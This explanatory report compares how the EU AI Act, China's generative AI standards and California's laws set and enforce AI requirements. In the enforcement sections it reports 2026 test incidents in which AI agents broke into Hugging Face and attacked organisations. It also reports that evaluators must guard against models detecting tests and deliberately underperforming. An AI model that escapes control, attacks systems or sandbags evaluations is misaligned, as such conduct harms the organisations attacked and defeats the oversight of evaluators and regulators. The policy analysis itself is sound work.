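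A rejected applicant who believes that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can request an explanation under Article 86. The employer must then describe the main elements of the decision and the tool's role in it. If she learns that the tool gave her 41 points, mostly because of a gap in her career, she can cite this in a complaint.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights are better placed than an individual to investigate a pattern. Article 77 gives them access to documentation, and if it does not settle the matter, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The Omnibus made two changes:

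- These bodies can now request information about any AI system the Act covers, where the old text mentioned only the listed high-risk uses.
- They have to go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. Before, they could use Article 77 to ask companies directly.

Fundamental rights bodies keep any power that other laws give them to question companies. But an equality body without such a power now depends on the market surveillance authority, which some countries have not appointed. All 27 states had named their fundamental rights bodies by June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act.

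Providers must report serious incidents themselves, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident. The triage firm would know that a patient had died, but the CV firm would have to recognise that a lower selection rate amounted to unlawful discrimination, which it has little incentive to do quickly.

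### Fines

Article 99 sets maximum fines as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat larger than medium-sized ones, except in fines for prohibited practices. The table shows the maximum for three invented companies.

| Breach | Maximum in the Act | Small firm, €20 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million | Large company, €2 billion |
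|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 million | €35 million | €140 million |
| High-risk duties or transparency rules | €15 million or 3% | €0.6 million | €3 million | €60 million |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €0.2 million | €1 million | €20 million |

Before the Omnibus, the mid-cap could have faced a fine of up to €15 million for breaching the high-risk rules. The legislators also introduced penalties for a system's original provider if it withholds the help it owes to a company that turns the system into a high-risk one. Member states set the detailed rules on penalties and decide whether authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital that misuses the CV tool may be fined in one country but not in another.

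### The AI Office as an inspector

The Omnibus moved some AI systems from national supervision to the AI Office. For example, a company that develops a large language model may also sell a CV tool built on it. The AI Office alone supervises that company, while the national authority remains responsible for a hospital that uses the tool. If the national authority finds a fault in the tool itself, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the national authority found the same fault in a small CV firm's product, it could have the product taken off the market within weeks.

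National authorities remain responsible for AI systems in critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and products covered by EU safety law, and for certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

The AI Office has several powers beyond those of an ordinary authority. It can make a company's promises legally binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them. It can also fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day, or up to about €274,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion. Where a system under its supervision needs an outside assessment before it can be sold, the Office is responsible for the assessment but must have a notified body carry it out.

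### Guidelines, decisions and the last word

Authorities also determine in practice what the Act's open terms mean. In its draft guidelines on classification, for example, the Commission already explains which recruitment tools it considers high-risk. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must also publish guidelines by August 2027 on how the high-risk requirements fit with product safety laws, and further guidelines on the duties of deployers. National authorities can also advise companies, so a firm might get slightly different advice in Spain and Poland.

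A decision in a single case can be more informative than a guideline. If an authority found that a recall of 75% was not "appropriate" for a CV tool because similar products reach 90%, other firms that learned of the decision would probably aim for 90%, although no legislator or standards body chose that level. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments. National authorities must report their measures to the Commission and the other member states, but this does not necessarily let competitors or applicants read the reasons.

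The CV firm could challenge an order before a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice to interpret the Act. Challenges to the AI Office's decisions go directly to the EU courts. The Court of Justice's interpretation of a word such as "appropriate" would bind every authority and override the Commission's guidelines. Such a ruling is likely to take years, because the high-risk rules have to apply first and somebody has to contest a decision. Until then, a provider that disagrees with a guideline has to either follow it or pay for a lawsuit.

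### Which authorities exist

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. Three counts from 2026 show slow progress, though they measure different things.

| Date | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | European Parliamentary Research Service | 8 of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list |
| June 2026 | artificialintelligenceact.eu | 9 states with both kinds of authority, 12 with partial arrangements, 6 with none |
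| November 2026 | Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος | 11 states with a final decision on a supervisor, 10 with a provisional one, 6 with none |

Each state needs a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates the notified bodies (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In November, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no supervisor, according to *Ευρώπη* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), a Greek news report that draws on Politico. Ten other states had provisional decisions, which the Commission confirmed still need formal approval. The remaining states had final decisions.

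Because of the delays, people in Denmark had no national authority to complain to even though the new transparency rules applied there, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported on 6 August in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). In Estonia, the responsible minister has said that decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. She would prefer central supervision by the EU. The Commission can take states to court over the delay, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked it to begin formal proceedings.

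These counts do not cover notified bodies, whose number in late 2026 is harder to establish. The legislators evidently expected a shortage, because the Omnibus lets bodies that already examine products such as medical devices assess the AI in them too, under certain conditions. These bodies must apply for a proper designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this interim power lasts 18 months, and so ends about six months before the high-risk rules for products take effect. It may help manufacturers that want an early assessment, but the bodies will need their designations by the time most manufacturers have to comply.

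As of December 2026, authorities cannot punish breaches of the high-risk requirements because those requirements do not yet apply. They have been able to act on most of the prohibitions since August 2025 and on the transparency rules since August 2026, but no fine or withdrawal order under the Act seems to have become public. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office took its first formal step on 29 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff that summer.

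### Is self-assessment too weak?

Under self-assessment, the CV firm has a conflict of interest because it builds the tool, chooses the fairness measure, sets the pass mark, judges the result and profits from a favourable judgement. The emotion recognition study suggests that even developers who look for faults in good faith can call a large gap acceptable. The toy sector, where manufacturers often certify their own products, still has many unsafe products after decades of experience.

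Outside assessment has weaknesses too. The provider pays the notified body and can usually choose it, so an examiner known to be strict may lose customers. A certificate also describes the system at the time of the examination, whereas the CV tool's results depend on who applies for each job. The cost would burden small providers, and requiring certificates would be pointless if there were too few bodies to issue them. If every recruitment tool needed a certificate in December 2027, some firms would have to wait regardless of how good their tools were.

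Defenders of self-assessment therefore rely on later checks. The provider has to document everything, and the prospect of an inspection should keep it honest. How well this works depends on how likely an inspection is. Suppose that better training data would cost the small CV firm €200,000 and that its maximum fine is €600,000. If authorities inspect one tool in fifty each year, the chance of an inspection within five years is about 10%, so the expected fine for not improving the data is at most about €60,000. If they inspect one in five, the chance is 67% and that limit rises to about €400,000. An inspection could also lead to an order to withdraw the tool, which could cost the firm far more than a fine and so strengthens the deterrent.

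By this reasoning, the argument that relies on later checks is sound in principle but weak at present, because 16 states had no supervisor with final approval in November 2026. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in general. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives governments another year to appoint and train inspectors.

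The Commission could also extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other listed areas by delegated act under Article 43, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It has little evidence on either point. Authorities could start collecting it in 2028 by drawing a random sample of recruitment tools from the EU database, reading their technical files and repeating one test from each. If most of the results held up, that would be a good argument for keeping internal control.

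## General-purpose models: a code of practice instead of a standard

A large language model has no single intended purpose, so the EU's legislators wrote separate rules for general-purpose models in Chapter V of the AI Act. They based the strictest duties on what a model can do. The technical detail comes from a voluntary code of practice, not a harmonised standard.

### Duties of every provider

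The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality". Nannini and colleagues stress that the law treats a model and a product built on it as separate objects. If a software firm builds a recruitment agent on another company's model, the high-risk rules apply to the firm and Chapter V applies to the model's developer.

Article 53 gives every provider of such a model four main duties:

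- write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

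### The threshold of 10^25 operations

A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to the most capable models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread through the many products built on the model. The Act treats a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to compare, the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

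A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, with numbers that can have decimal places. The total for a training run is:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, and the same chips would reach it in about seven hours.

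The threshold measures the computation used in training, not how dangerous the model is. It is practical because a developer can calculate that figure before the first safety test. But it ignores the quality of the data and the training method, so a model just below the threshold may be more capable than one above it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary in favour of the code, notes that the threshold captured every frontier model at the time and may change. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk.

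Article 55 also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and mitigate the systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. Like the high-risk requirements, these duties contain no limits or test procedures.

### How independent experts wrote the code

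The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. According to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, those responsible for the safety and security chapter had experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The three chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Six vice-chairs worked with them.

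The experts revised the text in rounds. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, explains how they used comments on the second draft and invites more through a survey and workshops with providers. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, nine months after the experts were appointed, which is less than a quarter of the time EN 18286 took.

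The process also differed from JTC 21's. Companies commented on the drafts, but their employees did not write them, and outsiders could read each draft as it appeared. No national bodies voted on the code. Instead, the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, confirmed that it was adequate.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter describes what a copyright policy should contain. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

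### From naming a risk to reporting it

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure in ten commitments and divides them into smaller measures. Suppose a company wants to release a language model that is unusually good at programming.

**Naming the risks.** Every signatory must examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
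- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks, such as threats to privacy. It writes scenarios for each risk, for example one in which a criminal gang uses the model to break into hospital networks.

The company writes a Safety and Security Framework, which divides each risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's present ability. The company decides that a model reaches the second tier for cyberattacks if it can break into 10 of 20 test networks on its own. A third tier requires breaking into networks as well protected as a bank's. Testing may not reveal everything a model can do, so the company must add a safety margin.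 It therefore counts a model as reaching the second tier once it breaks into 6 networks.

When evaluating the model, testers must match the skills and tools of the attackers in the scenario. They must also reduce the chance that the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is no riskier than an accepted reference model or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the example, the model breaks into 7 of the 20 networks. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but may express the estimate as a single word, such as "moderate".

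**Deciding and mitigating.** With the margin included, the model has reached the second tier, which the company's own framework allows it to release only with extra safeguards. The company might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, or give access only to vetted users. It must also protect the model against theft, including by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The company then assesses the risks again and may proceed only if it judges them acceptable.

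By the day of release, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report justifying its decision to release the model. The report includes the test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and describes the principles the model should follow and the topics it should refuse. The Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The release does not require the Office's approval.

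The company must update the report if it gives the model new tools or more computing time per answer, neither of which counts toward the compute threshold. It must also report serious incidents. The deadlines are the same as for high-risk systems, plus a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

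The provider sets the threshold. Suppose a second company puts the threshold for its second tier at breaking into 16 of 20 networks, with a margin of three. It could release the same model without extra safeguards, because the model broke into 7 networks, well below the 13 left after subtracting the margin. Both companies would have followed the same procedure, just as two makers of triage software could follow the draft standard on risk management with different limits. Some American laws also rely on developers' own safety frameworks.

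CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that providers decide how much risk they accept, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) makes a related case for risk tiers, which force people to settle how much risk they will accept and set definite points at which precautions start.

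These arguments are only partly convincing, because a signatory can revise its framework. It must record how and why it did so and send the AI Office the new version within five business days, and the framework must remain at least state of the art. But no clause expressly forbids loosening a tier, so a company that expects its next model to reach a tier could loosen that tier first. The AI Office would see the change and could object. How much the pre-defined criteria constrain a company depends on how critically the Office reviews such changes.

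### Signatories and refusals

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model above the compute threshold, so they have not yet had to do anything under the safety chapter.

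xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. It must therefore show by other adequate means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta did not sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in the same month that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Whether it goes far beyond the Act is debatable. Chapter V requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention frameworks, tiers or reports every six months, so a company can reasonably claim that it could meet the legal duty differently. Meta remains bound by that duty even though it refused the code. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories.

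### A signature is not a presumption

The code does not give signatories the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited harmonised standard. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The European Commission describes codes and standards as similar practical tools, but accepts that only standards carry the presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's researchers.

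Under the code, the company must justify its limit of 10 networks if the AI Office considers it too lax. If a cited standard had set that limit, the Office would instead have to overcome the presumption of conformity. The code therefore gives signatories less certainty, but leaves the Office freer to object when new evidence appears. Signing can still help a company that breaks the rules, because the Commission must consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

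### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

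| Date in 2026 | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| Late August | Sent its first requests for information |
| 11 September | Warned publicly that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models |
| October | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during testing |
| 6 November | Sent both companies further questions |
| Early December | Was assessing the replies and reportedly planning formal proceedings |

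Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he probably saw the letters. One set of questions concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

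Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier issued the September warning. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The incidents had happened in tests over the preceding months. Two OpenAI models had generated more than 700 agents that worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

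Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected proceedings in December or January. The Commission said it had sent only requests for information. No model evaluation, decision or fine under Chapter V had become public by early December.

### Whether the law covers tests

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the case as the first test of the rules. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, which is partly why the outcome is uncertain. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product is on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment.

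The code is clearer on this point. Signatories promise to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so a broken promise helps the Commission's case only if Article 55 also applies before release. If the courts decide that it does not, nobody could enforce these duties for models still in testing, the stage at which the summer's incidents happened.

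The case also exposed a limit of incident reporting, since a five-day deadline does little if the company has not noticed the breach. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

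### Do developers write their own requirements?

Critics can point out that the code resembles what leading developers were already doing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared the code's rule on risk criteria with the existing frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, based a template framework mainly on the code and partly on common elements of developers' own policies. On this view, the EU turned voluntary company policies into a way of complying with the law and let the companies choose the numbers.

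The rule on outside evaluation also has a gap. A company may skip the evaluation for a model that is no riskier than a reference model, and the reference may never have gone through the code's procedure. Any model released before the code can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Defenders of the code can reply that it adds duties a company might not have chosen, such as giving the AI Office an unredacted framework. Samwald and colleagues also define "state of the art" as going beyond the best practice that providers accept among themselves, so a signatory cannot justify a weak test by showing that its competitors use it too.

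But somebody outside the company must be able to tell whether the test was weak. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups warn that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This seems more useful than taking the drafting away from developers, since even a limit written by Parliament would achieve little if only the provider could measure whether a model had crossed it.

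### Is it too early for standards?

The best argument for a code is that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard. Samwald and colleagues call finding the most effective methods "an evolving challenge". If a cited standard contained a poor test, it would protect every company that passed the test until the Commission restricted or withdrew the reference. Mistakes in a code do less damage because a code doesn't give companies that protection.

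Experts agree about some measures, however. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, thought that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it, and 98% considered such audits technically feasible. The study prioritised eight measures, including these audits and incident reporting. These are expert opinions, not evidence that audits work. It is also easier to agree that somebody should test a model than to agree which results are acceptable.

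The Commission could therefore request standards for the more settled parts, such as the format of incident reports, how evaluators document tests, and the calculation of training compute. The code could continue to cover risk tiers until researchers know more. Standards take years to write, so waiting to make the first request until every question is settled would leave providers without the presumption of conformity for a long time.

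## Chinese and American ways of setting requirements

China sets pass marks for chatbots and other generative AI, including a limit on the share of harmless questions a model may refuse to answer. Several American states let developers choose their own limits but require them to publish those limits and follow them.

Both sets of rules cover less than the AI Act. The Chinese rules apply to generative services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only internally is exempt. The American laws mainly concern the few companies that train the largest models.

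### China's route from values to a list of risks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", a set of twelve official ideals that includes patriotism and harmony. Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and other people's rights, and make their services more accurate and reliable. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not explain how to carry out the assessment.

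TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the method for the assessment under Article 17 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, which follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies, describes the document as a clear standard for that assessment. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a later national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has almost the same tests and took effect on 1 November 2025.

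Both texts list 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
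| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers about medicine or finance |

The groups follow the order of Article 4, so a provider can trace each value in the regulation to particular test questions. No harmonised standard under the AI Act yet links fundamental rights to test questions in this way. The Chinese test checks for discriminatory content, not unequal results, so a chatbot that gave lower scores to job applicants from one ethnic group could pass if it never wrote anything offensive about them.

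### Question banks and pass marks

The provider has to write three banks of test questions and update them at least once a month. It then draws a random sample from each.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum per subject | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, 20 for each of the others | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
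| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each subject, such as China's political system, history, gender or health | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% threshold applies to what the model produces before any further processing. A company therefore cannot reach it by filtering the output of an unsafe model, whereas the provider of an image generator might use a filter to comply with the European ban on intimate images. The standard also requires developers to treat output safety as a main measure of quality during training.

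The cap on refusals stops developers from making a model safe by having it refuse so often that it is useless. It also means that a model that declined every question about China's political system would fail, so the developer has to train it to give answers that the authorities accept.

Training data must also meet numerical thresholds. The provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", the official term for undesirable material. People must then check at least 4,000 items from the filtered data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Software must check at least 10% of the data and find at least 98% of what it checks acceptable.

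### A model that fails by refusing too much

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot and gets these results:

| Test | Result | Rate | Required | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, judged by people | 926 of 1,000 answers acceptable | 92.6% | At least 90% | Yes |
| Harmful content, judged by software | 912 of 1,000 answers acceptable | 91.2% | At least 90% | Yes |
| Questions to refuse | 287 of 300 refused | 95.7% | At least 95% | Yes |
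| Questions to answer | 18 of 300 refused | 6.0% | At most 5% | No |

The chatbot fails because it refused 18 harmless questions and the limit is 15. The company could make it less cautious so that it refuses only 12, but if it then refuses only 283 of the questions it should refuse, it fails the other test, which requires 285. Developers of CV-screening software face a similar choice between two kinds of error. For the chatbot, the state has already set limits on both errors, and the developer has to build a model that can distinguish harmless questions from those it should refuse.

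These pass marks are less strict than they look. The samples of 300 are small, so a model that refuses 6% of harmless questions would still pass a little more than one test in four by luck. The 90% is an average over all risks, so a model can pass while failing on one of them. If the provider writes the minimum of 20 questions on privacy among 2,000, about 10 will appear in a sample of 1,000, and a model that revealed private information in every one of those answers would lose only one percentage point. The test of questions the model should refuse might not catch this either, because its question bank need not cover privacy.

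The provider also writes the questions and the rules for judging the answers. The minimum numbers of questions per risk add up to 1,130, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. Two providers could therefore report the same result, such as 92%, after quite different tests.

### Filing and enforcement

"GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, so companies are formally free to ignore it, much as European companies may ignore a harmonised standard. Its force comes from the filing process. The Standardization Administration of China states that the standard supports filing and registration, testing and evaluation. Under the 2024 document, a provider submits an assessment report when it files, and it can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the assessment itself, at least three responsible people must sign, including the company's legal representative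 and the head of legal affairs or another senior manager.

The 2024 document also requires a company that builds on someone else's foundation model to choose one that has been through the filing process. This gives small developers a reason to check their suppliers, which the AI Act tries to achieve through written agreements.

On paper, failing a test does not automatically keep a service off the market. The provider may explain that another measure achieves the same effect or describe how it plans to meet the requirement later, and the report then records that it "partially" meets the requirements. The authorities decide what to do with such a report, and they can order a provider that breaks the Interim Measures to correct the problem or suspend the service.

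How closely companies follow the standards is uncertain. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* expresses doubt that they will always do so while rushing to release new models.

China's rules on AI services that imitate a human personality, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The danger of these services may come from months of conversation rather than a single bad answer, so testing them with separate questions is unlikely to reveal it. The draft rules that the Chinese internet regulator published in December 2025 dealt with how people use the service. For example, they required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, which an inspector can check by timing a session. They also required a human operator to take over if a user spoke of killing themselves.

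### California: publish a framework and follow it

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so the most detailed requirements come from the states. California matters most because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis by the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

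SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties fall on developers that also have an annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

- write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases it
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
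- protect employees who report serious risks

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lets the developer decide how capable a model may become, or how likely such an incident may be, before the developer has to act. The developer describes these thresholds in its framework.

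If a developer fails to follow its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so what used to be company policy is now enforceable. A developer may change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer sends the new version to the AI Office instead, so outsiders may learn less about the change.

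New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is another of these state laws, which rely on developers' frameworks, audits, or both.

### Audits that remain voluntary

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with Californian law to register with the state from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years.

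SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditors, which the state will designate as "independent verification organisations" if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. They may accept payment from the company they assess, but the amount may not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one, and the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out making an audit a condition of developing or using AI in California.

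Companies might still want an audit if it helped them in court, and California's legislators changed their minds about how much it should help:

1. Under an early version, a developer whose model had a certificate would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage.
2. A later version made this a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove.
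3. Under the enacted law, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The second version resembled the European presumption of conformity, but it would have applied in private lawsuits rather than in disputes with an authority. By dropping it, the legislators protected injured people from a weak certificate but removed the strongest incentive to obtain one. They also narrowed the audit. In an earlier draft, auditors would have checked whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and other qualities, whereas the final law covers audits of a company's internal controls and processes. California, like JTC 21, thus came to prefer procedures over results.

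Audits are compulsory in one narrower field, companion chatbots. SB 1119, also from September 2026, requires their operators to undergo independent child safety audits, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* notes.

Nine days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, Newsom asked a group of experts whether California should go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November they recommended that the state rather than the companies set baseline standards, that independent testers examine models during training, development and deployment, and that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and a new governor takes office in January. If the legislature adopts them, California will have abandoned the central idea of SB 53 within about two years.

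### The voluntary federal framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions, which a bank introducing a customer chatbot could apply as follows:

- **Govern:** The bank decides who is responsible for the chatbot and who can switch it off.
- **Map:** It works out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong, such as false information about fees.
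- **Measure:** It tests how often the chatbot gives false information.
- **Manage:** It decides whether that is acceptable, and what to do if it is not.

Like the European draft on risk management, the NIST framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. However, no American law gives the framework's users a general presumption of compliance.

State laws nevertheless give NIST's work some legal weight. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their own frameworks. According to Mondaq, auditors registering under AB 1405 must submit a procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of NIST and ISO, and companies may be able to reuse audits under NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A voluntary document can thus become hard to avoid, as harmonised standards have in Europe.

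The US federal government prefers self-regulation. In September 2026, the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord that President Trump described as a way to "self-police" AI development, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

### The three designs compared

The table compares the methods of the European rules for high-risk systems, the Chinese rules for generative services and California's SB 53. It does not compare how safe the results are, because the rules regulate different things.

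| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the values? | Parliament and Council set general goals; standards bodies and providers fill in most of the detail | The government names the values; a state standards committee turns them into 31 risks | Legislators define catastrophic harm; developers choose their thresholds |
| How precise is the requirement? | Few numbers; providers set their own pass marks | Fixed pass marks, but providers write the questions | Exact duties to publish and report; no common safety limit |
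| Who checks before release? | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | The provider or an agency it hires; the authorities receive the report | The developer, with an outside audit if it wants one |
| What can follow a failure? | Correction, withdrawal, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Problems with the filing, an order to correct, or suspension of the service | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

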